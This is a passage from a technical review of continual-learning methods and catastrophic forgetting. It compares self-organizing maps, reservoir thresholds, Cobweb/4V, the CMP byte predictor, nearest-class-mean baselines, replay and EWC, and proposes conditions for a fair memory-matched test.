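Urbanik and Gajewski (2025), in *SatSOM*, keep the individual rates and radii but measure ordinary distance. When unit $b$ wins, every unit $i$ learns by

$$\theta_i = \exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma_b\sigma_i}\right), \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \lambda_i\theta_i\,(x - w_i)$$

where $d_i$ is the grid distance to the winner, $\lambda_i$ is the unit's learning rate and $\sigma_i$ is its radius. Both then shrink in proportion to how strongly the unit took part:

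$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i\, e^{-0.01\,\theta_i}, \qquad \sigma_i \leftarrow \sigma_i\, e^{-0.2\,\theta_i}$$

The radius shrinks much faster than the learning rate. A unit starts with a learning rate of 0.5 and a radius of 10. After 20 wins, its radius is about 0.2, so it hardly affects its neighbours, but its learning rate is still 0.41. If it won a new input, its weights would still move 41% of the way towards that input. At these settings, the early protection comes mainly from leaving neighbouring units almost unchanged, and the map needs plenty of spare units for new classes.

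Urbanik and Gajewski trained a map of 10,000 units on raw pixels, one class at a time, in one pass through the data. Each unit learns a set of label scores, and the units nearest the input vote on the answer. They compared the map with k-nearest neighbours, which stores every training image and takes a vote among the five most similar, and with dynamic sparse distributed memory (DSDM), which is derived from Kanerva's design. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

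| Method | Fashion-MNIST: last class | All classes | Forgetting | KMNIST: last class | All classes | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 91.8% | 85.0% | 7.5 | 97.7% | 96.1% | 1.8 |
| SatSOM | 90.3% | 77.0% | 14.9 | 94.7% | 90.1% | 5.4 |
| CSOM | 88.2% | 75.1% | 13.1 | 88.6% | 81.6% | 7.0 |
| DSDM | 80.4% | 66.3% | 15.7 | 73.5% | 70.3% | 3.6 |
| Plain map | 57.5% | 32.1% | 37.0 | 54.0% | 23.7% | 35.3 |
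| DendSOM | 27.4% | 16.6% | 11.3 | 12.9% | 11.0% | 2.0 |

SatSOM more than doubled the plain map's final accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and nearly quadrupled it on KMNIST. Its lead over CSOM on Fashion-MNIST is within the variation between runs. DendSOM, which uses several smaller maps, learned almost nothing on KMNIST, so it forgot only two points.

K-nearest neighbours is a useful check on the forgetting measure because it never discards an image. Its measured forgetting on Fashion-MNIST is still 7.5 points, because shirts and coats that arrive later are easy to confuse with the clothes it has already stored. Perhaps half of SatSOM's 14.9 points could have the same cause. Much of the FlyModel's memory loss must also come from competition between classes, since its old weights do not change.

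SatSOM learns prototypes of whole images rather than features, and it needs roughly one prototype for every four or five training images. The raw-pixel comparison did not include an MLP, with or without replay.

### Total accuracy peaks at intermediate sparsity

None of these designs settles how sparse a code should be. Manneschi, Lin and Vasilaki (2021), in *SpaRCe*, varied sparsity directly in *reservoir computing*, where a fixed random network with internal loops, the reservoir, turns a sequence into a large pattern of activity. Training normally changes only the weights from the reservoir to the output. SpaRCe adds a threshold to each reservoir unit, so that an activity $V_i$ becomes

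$$x_i = \text{sign}(V_i)\,\max(0,\; |V_i| - \theta_i)$$

Each unit's threshold starts at a chosen percentile of its activity. At the 90th percentile, for example, the unit is off for 90% of inputs. The thresholds then adapt slowly to reduce the output error, which is propagated back one step through the output weights but not into the reservoir.

The reservoir had 1,000 units and received MNIST images one column at a time. Manneschi and colleagues trained it either on half the digits and then the others one by one, or on ten differently scrambled versions of the dataset. With sparser codes, the network forgot less but learned each new task less well, so accuracy over all the tasks rose with sparsity to a peak and then fell. The best code was sparser when the network had more tasks to learn.

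A separate test measured how many sequences the network could memorise when it trained on them together. The network memorised the most with about half its units active, which gives the greatest number of possible codes, as in French's calculation for eight hidden units. The best sparsity for storage may therefore differ from the best sparsity for retention.

At its best setting, SpaRCe scored 0.87 on new classes and 0.90 on scrambled inputs. A score of 1 means matching the accuracy on the first task just after learning it. The same reservoir without thresholds scored 0.1 on both tests. Manneschi and colleagues cite Kemker's results for MLPs, in which EWC scored 0.13 and 0.75. GeppNet, which uses replay, scored 0.92 and 0.36. SpaRCe was the only one of these methods to do well on both tests, although the MLPs received whole images and the reservoir received columns.

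Most of the benefit came from the starting thresholds, and adapting them raised the best score by only about five points. Setting the starting thresholds requires seeing the inputs, or signals with the same statistics, in advance, and choosing the percentile requires validation data from the sequence. A system that meets unexpected tasks would have neither the advance sample nor the validation data.

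### Restructuring, sparse updates or the learning rule?

A system that resists forgetting usually differs from an MLP in several ways at once. Barari, Kim and MacLellan (2025), in *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation*, tried to separate three of them in Cobweb/4V, which sorts images into a tree of concepts. Each node stores the number of images it has received, the mean and spread of every pixel, and a table of labels. A new image enters at the root and moves down. At each branching point the program can add the image to an existing child, create a new child, merge two children or split one. It chooses the option with the highest *category utility*:

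$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(C_k)\,\big[H(\text{parent}) - H(C_k)\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of children, $P(C_k)$ is the share of images in child $k$, and $H$ measures uncertainty about the images' features. Suppose half of a node's images have a certain feature, an uncertainty of one bit. Dividing them into two equal children, one with the feature and one without, gives a utility of 0.5. Dividing them at random gives 0.

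The experiments used raw pixels from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of abdominal scans from MedMNIST. One class appeared only in the first two of ten training blocks, while the others kept appearing. In a similar earlier experiment on MNIST, neural networks' accuracy on the chosen digit fell to nearly zero without replay and declined steadily even when they could replay 1,000 stored examples. Cobweb/4V lost accuracy only gradually.

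The first of the new experiments fixed the shape of the tree and disabled merging and splitting. Accuracy fell on both the chosen class and the others, but forgetting remained gradual. Restructuring therefore helps the system learn, but it is not the main reason forgetting is gradual. The fixed tree also did not have a leaf for each training image, so memorising individual images cannot fully explain the gradual forgetting.

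For the second experiment, Barari and colleagues built CobwebNN, a neural network that imitates the tree but learns by gradient descent. It can update either one path through the tree or all paths in proportion to their probability. Both versions forgot roughly the same amount. Barari and colleagues say in the abstract that sparse updates help reduce interference, but in the discussion they call the result of this experiment inconclusive. The result is evidence that, at least in this network, updating fewer units is not enough by itself to reduce forgetting.

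The third experiment compared the fixed-shape Cobweb/4V with the one-path version of CobwebNN. CobwebNN's accuracy on the chosen class dropped sharply, while Cobweb/4V's stayed stable. Cobweb/4V was also better on the classes still in training, though its lead shrank over time. Barari and colleagues credit its "information-theoretic" learning, but the relevant rule is a plain average:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{x - \mu}{N+1}$$

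where $\mu$ is a node's mean image and $N$ is the number of images it has already received. This is the shrinking learning rate that some competitive networks use, whereas CobwebNN's updates give recent images more weight than early ones.

The training schedule suits this rule. On MNIST, the chosen digit contributes about 6,000 images in the first two blocks, while each of the other digits contributes 600. By the time the chosen digit disappears, its nodes therefore have high counts and hardly move. A class with only a few early examples would get much less protection.

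The two systems also differ in other ways. For example, Cobweb/4V learns how much each pixel varies within a concept, whereas CobwebNN assumes the same variation everywhere. A cleaner test would give CobwebNN the shrinking learning rate and change nothing else. Barari and colleagues suggest such a learning-rate rule as future work.

### A sparse, local learner on text

The newest test, on language, comes from two July 2026 papers about the Cognitive Memory Primitive (CMP), a model that predicts the next byte of a text. Both papers (Atmuri, Kumar and Bhogarajula, 2026; Atmuri and Bhogarajula, 2026) are titled *The Art of Not Forgetting*, and their results agree to four decimal places, so they report the same runs and count as one study. The earlier version presents forgetting as a possible consequence of how backpropagation assigns credit. The later version drops this argument and claims only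 that CMP forgets less in these tests.

CMP gives every byte two fixed random vectors. It multiplies one vector for the previous byte by one for the current byte, number by number, and keeps the 64 largest of the 1,024 results. A small memory stores these sparse codes and retrieves similar ones. Further steps produce a coarser code and a record of what that code failed to predict. One layer of output weights combines all these signals, and each set of weights changes by

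$$\Delta W = \eta\,(\text{target} - \text{prediction})\,\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the signal feeding it. The earlier paper calls this learning "gradient-free", but for a single output layer with this kind of prediction it is exactly the gradient step. What CMP avoids is sending the error any further back.

CMP also slows learning in weight matrices that have already changed. After training on each kind of text, or domain, it adds the average distance that each matrix's weights have moved to a running total, $I$, and divides that matrix's later updates by $1 + 5I$. When $I$ reaches 1, the matrix learns at a sixth of its original speed. Like many forms of EWC, this needs a signal that a domain has ended, although CMP is never told which domain it is in.

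The main sequence had 15 domains, including Wikipedia, Shakespeare, program code and Hindi. The score is the number of bits the model needs per byte, so lower is better. Forgetting is the average rise in this score on old domains. Using more training data, Atmuri and colleagues compared CMP with a transformer of the same size, about 6.5 million parameters.

| Model | Rise on old domains, bits per byte |
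|---|---|
| Transformer, no protection | 2.79 |
| Transformer with online EWC | 2.25 |
| CMP | 0.15 |

CMP therefore forgot about 15 times less than the transformer with EWC. On text it had just learned, CMP needed about 3.1 to 3.3 bits per byte, and both papers report that a transformer of this size does far better. Even so, CMP probably ended with a lower (better) score on the old domains. Its score there would be about 3.4, and the transformer with EWC would have had to start at around 1.1 to end with the same score, which would be remarkably low for so small a model.

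A caption in the earlier paper lists five domains for the comparison, but the later paper implies the full 15. The same forgetting figure, 0.2353, also appears for both a 15-domain run and a separate five-domain run. Two different experiments are unlikely to match to four decimal places, so one of the labels is probably wrong. The code would help settle this, but Atmuri and Bhogarajula have not published it.

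CMP's forgetting also depended on the order of the domains. In five-domain tests with less data, it ranged from 0.24 in the original order to 0.44 in reverse. Even 0.44 is far below the transformer's 2.25, but the transformer was not tested in the other orders. CMP also learned little that applied to new material. On domains it had not yet trained on, it did worse than a simple table of which byte tends to follow which, by an average of 0.40 bits.

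The comparison does not isolate the effect of local learning, because the transformer learned its features while CMP's input codes were fixed, and only CMP had the brake. Atmuri and colleagues also compared sparse and dense versions of CMP on split MNIST and found no difference. This is weak evidence either way about sparsity, because the model was predicting the next byte of an image rather than classifying the digit, and neither version forgot anything.

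They also tried to improve CMP's accuracy by replacing its first step with four stacked layers from another of their models. That model needed only about 2.5 bits per byte on a single domain, but the combination needed 3.48, more than the original CMP's 3.27. They suspect the stacked layers produced dense codes, which the memory could not match reliably.

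## What else could explain the reported advantages?

Like CMP, some other competitive networks differ from their baselines in several ways at once, and any of these differences could explain better retention. A few studies come close to changing one thing at a time.

### Frozen features

A network that works on frozen features can't forget them, and good features make even a simple classifier accurate. A *nearest-class-mean* classifier is a useful check. For each class $c$ it stores one vector, the average of the features $\phi(x)$ of that class's $N_c$ training examples:

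$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{x\,\in\,c}\phi(x)$$

A nearest-mean classifier averages the training examples in each class, then assigns a new input to the class with the nearest average. Each average depends only on its own class, so the order of training makes no difference. The classifier has no hidden units that could compete.

In *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?*, Bayle, Mermillod and French (2025) compared this classifier with published results for DSDM, the Kanerva-derived memory that grows as data arrive. Both used features from a ResNet-18 image network pretrained on ImageNet.

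| Dataset | Nearest class mean | DSDM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 63.3% |
| CORe50 (everyday objects) | 65.7% | 57.6% |

DSDM was ten points better than a single average per class on CIFAR-100, so storing many patterns per class can help. On the other two datasets, the single average did better.

The choice of features can matter more than the choice of method. *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning* (2022) applied a nearest-class-mean classifier to features from a pretrained transformer and reached 83.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, beating most continual-learning methods that started from the same transformer. The same classifier scored 30 points lower with ResNet-18 features. An accuracy figure on frozen features therefore means little without a nearest-class-mean result on the same features. The main comparison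 by Bricken and colleagues does not include one. Frozen features can't explain why their SDMLP beat a ReLU network, though, because both networks received the same features.

Fixed features can work well even without pretraining. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) tested RanDumb in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*. RanDumb multiplies raw pixels by fixed random numbers and takes sines and cosines of the results. It then assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean, correcting for features that vary together. In the table below, each task contains one class and each method sees the data once.

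| Method | Stored examples | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0 | 10.1% | 10.6% | 1.0% |
| Plain replay | 500 | 84.4% | 40.6% | 12.5% |
| Nearest class mean | 0 | 82.0% | 27.7% | 10.0% |
| RanDumb | 0 | 98.3% | 55.6% | 28.6% |
| Training on all classes together | – | 98.3% | 74.2% | 33.0% |

RanDumb retains old classes with dense codes, in which almost every sine and cosine is nonzero, so a system can do this without sparse codes or competition. But the FlyModel's accuracy fell almost to chance when its designers removed competition. Dense codes with only positive values share a large common part, which makes the totals for different classes similar. RanDumb's correction probably removes this common part, as competition does in the FlyModel.

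Frozen features can also fail when later tasks don't resemble the pretraining data. Bayle and colleagues generated images of random noise and labelled each one by which side of a random plane it fell on. An image network trained on the raw pixels classified about 81% correctly, but classifiers that received ResNet-18 features could not learn the task.

### Memory that grows with the data

Kemker and colleagues tested GeppNet, which uses a self-organizing map as its hidden layer. When new MNIST classes arrived one at a time, GeppNet scored 0.92 and an MLP scored 0.18, where 1 means no loss compared with training on everything at once. But GeppNet stored all its training data and replayed them. It took up 190 MB, compared with 1.91 MB for the MLP. The difference is almost exactly the size of 60,000 MNIST images at four bytes per pixel. Kemker and colleagues did not give an MLP the same stored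 images, so we can't tell from this result what the map contributed.

*Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of memory, because it varies the size of a plain replay buffer. With small buffers, replay scored between 0.717 and 0.760, well below the 0.874 of the paper's own method. With buffers about ten times larger, of 20, 50 and 80 examples, replay scored 0.807, 0.833 and 0.882. Replay therefore beat the paper's method only with the largest buffer, which was generous given that each class had only 100 training examples.

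A method can also use a lot of memory without storing any examples. RanDumb, for example, has 25,000 features and stores a table of how each pair varies together. The table has about 313 million distinct entries, over six times the number of pixel values in the MNIST training set.

### Output layers that leave absent classes alone

An MLP classifier usually turns its output scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A training step then changes the score of class $k$ in proportion to

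$$y_k - p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network gives an absent class a probability of 0.3, every step pushes that class's score down in proportion to 0.3. The FlyModel and nearest-class-mean classifiers never do this, because they update only the correct class.

The design of the output layer may account for much of the benefit of some competitive systems. The FlyModel lost 21 points when its outputs were trained with logistic regression, and the SDMLP lost 43 points when its output units were given a bias. In both cases, the competition between hidden units was unchanged.

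Giving an MLP similar protection has had mixed results. ER-ACE is a replay method in which new examples compete only with classes in the current batch, so they do not lower the scores of absent classes. In Prabhu and colleagues' single-class tests, with 500 stored examples, it beat plain replay on MNIST (87.8% against 84.4%) but did worse on CIFAR-100 (8.2% against 12.5%). It handles one-class tasks badly because a new example has no other new class to compete with and so teaches the network very little. *Multi-Scale Structural Features* likewise found that, with a small buffer, ER-ACE kept what it had learned but learned little that was new.

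### Slower learning

Small updates leave old answers mostly intact, whether or not the units compete. This may be why Cobweb/4V, whose averages change more slowly as examples accumulate, retained more than CobwebNN in the tests by Barari and colleagues.

A continual-learning method may retain old tasks only because it learns less from new ones. A simple control for this is to train the ordinary network with a much lower learning rate. *RECALL* (2026), a study of models that control robots, includes such a control. Its standard training peaks at a learning rate of $2.5\times10^{-5}$ and decays to $2.5\times10^{-6}$, while the control stays at $2.5\times10^{-8}$. A continual-learning method should beat such a control on old and new tasks taken together.

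Measuring only retention would make GeppNet look far better than the MLP, even though GeppNet learned new data much less well. On permuted MNIST, it kept 91% of the ideal accuracy on the first version of the dataset, compared with 43% for the MLP. Just after training on each new version, GeppNet averaged only 24% on that version, compared with over 99% for the MLP.

### Easy tests and unequal training

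The same method can score very differently on the same images, depending on how the researchers divide them into tasks. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) tests a corrected form of EWC on CIFAR-100 in the class-incremental setting. Its final accuracy was 46.9% with five tasks, 29.4% with ten and 18.0% with twenty.

MNIST can make an ordinary result look impressive. A nearest-class-mean classifier scores 82.0% using only ten average images, regardless of how the digits are divided. The SDMLP's 69% on split MNIST is far above the ReLU network's 21%, but 13 points below that classifier's score. RanDumb matched a network trained for one pass on all the digits together, so MNIST leaves little room to measure the benefit of learning better features.

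The amount of training can also differ between the methods being compared. On split CIFAR-10, with 10,000 hidden units, the FlyModel scored 82%, the SDMLP 71% and EWC 65%. The FlyModel saw each task's data once, while the other two trained for 2,000 passes per task. The FlyModel would not benefit much from extra passes, because its weights are running totals, but a network trained by backpropagation might have forgotten less with fewer passes.

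### Baselines with room for improvement

Liu and Chang also explain why EWC often does so badly. It estimates the importance of an output weight from the square of $p_k - y_k$, the predicted probability minus the target. This square is 0.16 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, but only 0.0001 at 0.99, so EWC gives the least protection to the correct answers the network is most confident in.

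The correction reverses the sign of every output score while EWC calculates importance. With two classes, this swaps the probabilities, so a probability of 0.99 for the correct class becomes 0.01, and the squared gradient with respect to the score rises from 0.0001 to 0.98. On CIFAR-100 split into ten equal tasks, the correction raised EWC's final accuracy from 10.6% to 29.4%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 50 classes learned first and the rest in ten steps, accuracy rose from 5.8% to 58.9%.

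Bricken and colleagues had found a similar flaw and corrected it differently before comparing EWC with the SDMLP. They concluded that earlier reports that EWC fails in the class-incremental setting were inaccurate. A competitive network that beats uncorrected EWC may therefore fail to beat a well-tuned version. The flaw probably matters less in the comparison between CMP and a transformer, because a model is rarely close to certain about the next byte of text.

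EWC's weight-by-weight estimates may also miss much of the difference in sensitivity between layers, as Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Layers Matter*. They measured how sharply the error of pretrained networks rises when the weights in each layer change. In a ResNet-50, the most sensitive layer was about 135 times as sensitive as the least sensitive one. They report better accuracy and less forgetting when EWC protects early layers more strongly.

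### How well do small replay buffers work?

Replay depends heavily on the size of the buffer and on which examples it holds. *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers* (2026) gives these final accuracies on split CIFAR-100, all with the same replay-based training method:

| Stored images | Random selection | Best selection method |
|---|---|---|
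| 100 | 21.9% | 33.4% |
| 500 | 36.7% | 47.8% |
| 2,000 | 51.3% | 58.4% |

The largest buffer holds 4% of the training images. With 500 images, better selection improved results by 11 points, so a comparison that uses random selection may understate how well replay can work. But very small buffers are unreliable. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) found severe forgetting with 30 to 100 stored examples on split MNIST, and unstable results with 50 on split CIFAR-100.

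EWC uses extra memory too, because it usually stores an old value and an importance for every weight. The larger the network, the more images would fit in the same space. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so EWC's extra numbers take up roughly 90 MB, enough for 29,000 CIFAR images. For a network with 100,000 weights, they take up 0.8 MB, enough for 260 images.

### Does competition add anything to these methods?

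The best evidence that combining the SDMLP with other methods helps is that its accuracy on split CIFAR-10 rose from 71% to 86% when EWC was added. Memory aware synapses (MAS), a variant of EWC, did almost as well, reaching 84% with the SDMLP compared with 67% in an ordinary network, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular way of estimating how important each weight is. Bricken and colleagues did not test the SDMLP with replay.

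Bayle and colleagues' Online Patch Redundancy Eliminator (OPRE) combines stored images with a matching rule much like ART's. It cuts each image into 64 patches and stores a patch only if no stored patch is close enough to it. Before classifying new images, it rebuilds the old ones from the stored patches and trains a new network on them. Bayle and colleagues compared OPRE with GDumb, which trains in the same way on a random selection of whole images, and gave both methods the same amount of memory. OPRE scored 89.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with GDumb's 86.9%, and 64.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 56.6%.

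Much of OPRE's advantage may come from its coarser colours. Bayle and colleagues attribute the advantage to removing redundant patches, but OPRE also reduces each colour value from 256 levels to six. By their figures, this alone would shrink the CIFAR-10 training set from 153.6 MB to 51.2 MB, and matching patches then reduces it only to about 42 MB. GDumb stored images at full precision, so it had room for about 13,600 of them. With six-level colours, it could have kept about 41,000 of the 50,000 training images.

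### When replay or EWC is not an option

Replay requires permission and space to keep old data. Medical records or private photographs may have to be deleted after training, and a small device may not have enough storage. Liu and Chang add that a small sample can misrepresent the old data. They also warn that direct comparisons between methods that store examples and methods that don't can be misleading.

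EWC doesn't store examples, but it requires a signal when a task ends. Software can try to detect the boundaries between tasks, but that adds another part that can fail. If the data change gradually, there may be no clear boundary.

A local learner such as the FlyModel or fuzzy ARTMAP needs neither a replay buffer nor a boundary signal. It can also make predictions at any point during training, whereas GDumb and OPRE must first train a network. These advantages can make a local learner useful even if replay is more accurate.

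However, nearest-class-mean classifiers share these advantages, so a competitive network needs to outperform them too. Fuzzy ARTMAP can also end up storing training data. When a category has learned only one image, the first half of its template is that image. At the vigilance that produced 56,000 categories from 60,000 images, most templates must contain an exact copy of a training image, so the network offers no more privacy than a replay buffer.

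### A fair test

A fair test would use the class-incremental setting and compare a competitive network with an MLP using replay, an MLP using corrected EWC, an MLP with a very low learning rate and a nearest-class-mean classifier. It would also include two versions of one MLP that differ only in whether the hidden units compete, each with and without replay. The following conditions would apply to every system:

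1. All systems receive the same features. One round uses frozen pretrained features, and another uses raw pixels.
2. All systems have the same total memory in bytes. The total includes weights, templates, importance estimates, running sums and stored examples.
3. All systems make the same number of passes over each task's data. Researchers run the test with one pass and again with many, because one pass may leave an MLP undertrained, while thousands encourage forgetting. They also report the total computation, since replay adds work to each pass.
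4. All systems learn the classes in the same set of random orders. The order can matter a great deal, as it did for CMP in the tests by Atmuri and Bhogarajula.
5. Researchers try the same number of settings for each system, using a separate sequence of classes.
6. They report accuracy on the old classes, on the newest classes and on all classes together.

The memory condition makes a large difference for fuzzy ARTMAP. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so at one byte per pixel and one for the label, a stored image takes 785 bytes. A fuzzy ARTMAP box has 1,568 weights. With fast learning, each weight equals a pixel value or its complement and fits in one byte, so a box with its label takes 1,569 bytes, about twice as much as a stored image.

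The MLP must also store its own weights. With 100 hidden units it has 79,510 of them, counting biases, which take up 318,040 bytes at four bytes each. If fuzzy ARTMAP has $C$ categories, an MLP with the same total memory can store

$$\frac{1569\,C - 318040}{785}$$

images for replay.

| Fuzzy ARTMAP categories | Total memory | Images the MLP can store |
|---|---|---|
| 203 | 0.32 MB | 0 |
| 500 | 0.78 MB | 594 |
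| 5,000 | 7.8 MB | About 9,600 |
| 56,000 | 88 MB | All 60,000, with 40 MB to spare |

Fuzzy ARTMAP has the advantage when memory is very tight, because the MLP's weights alone take up as much memory as about 200 categories. The result also depends on numerical precision. If a program stores each box weight in four bytes, 500 categories take up as much memory as the MLP plus about 3,600 images. EWC would add two numbers per weight to this MLP, or 0.64 MB, which is enough for 810 images.

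Published results suggest a baseline that a network with 500 categories would have to beat. In the MNIST tests with one class per task, plain replay with 500 images scored 84.4%, and the best replay method scored 91.9%. A nearest-class-mean classifier scored 82.0% with ten average images, which take up only 31 kilobytes at four bytes per value.
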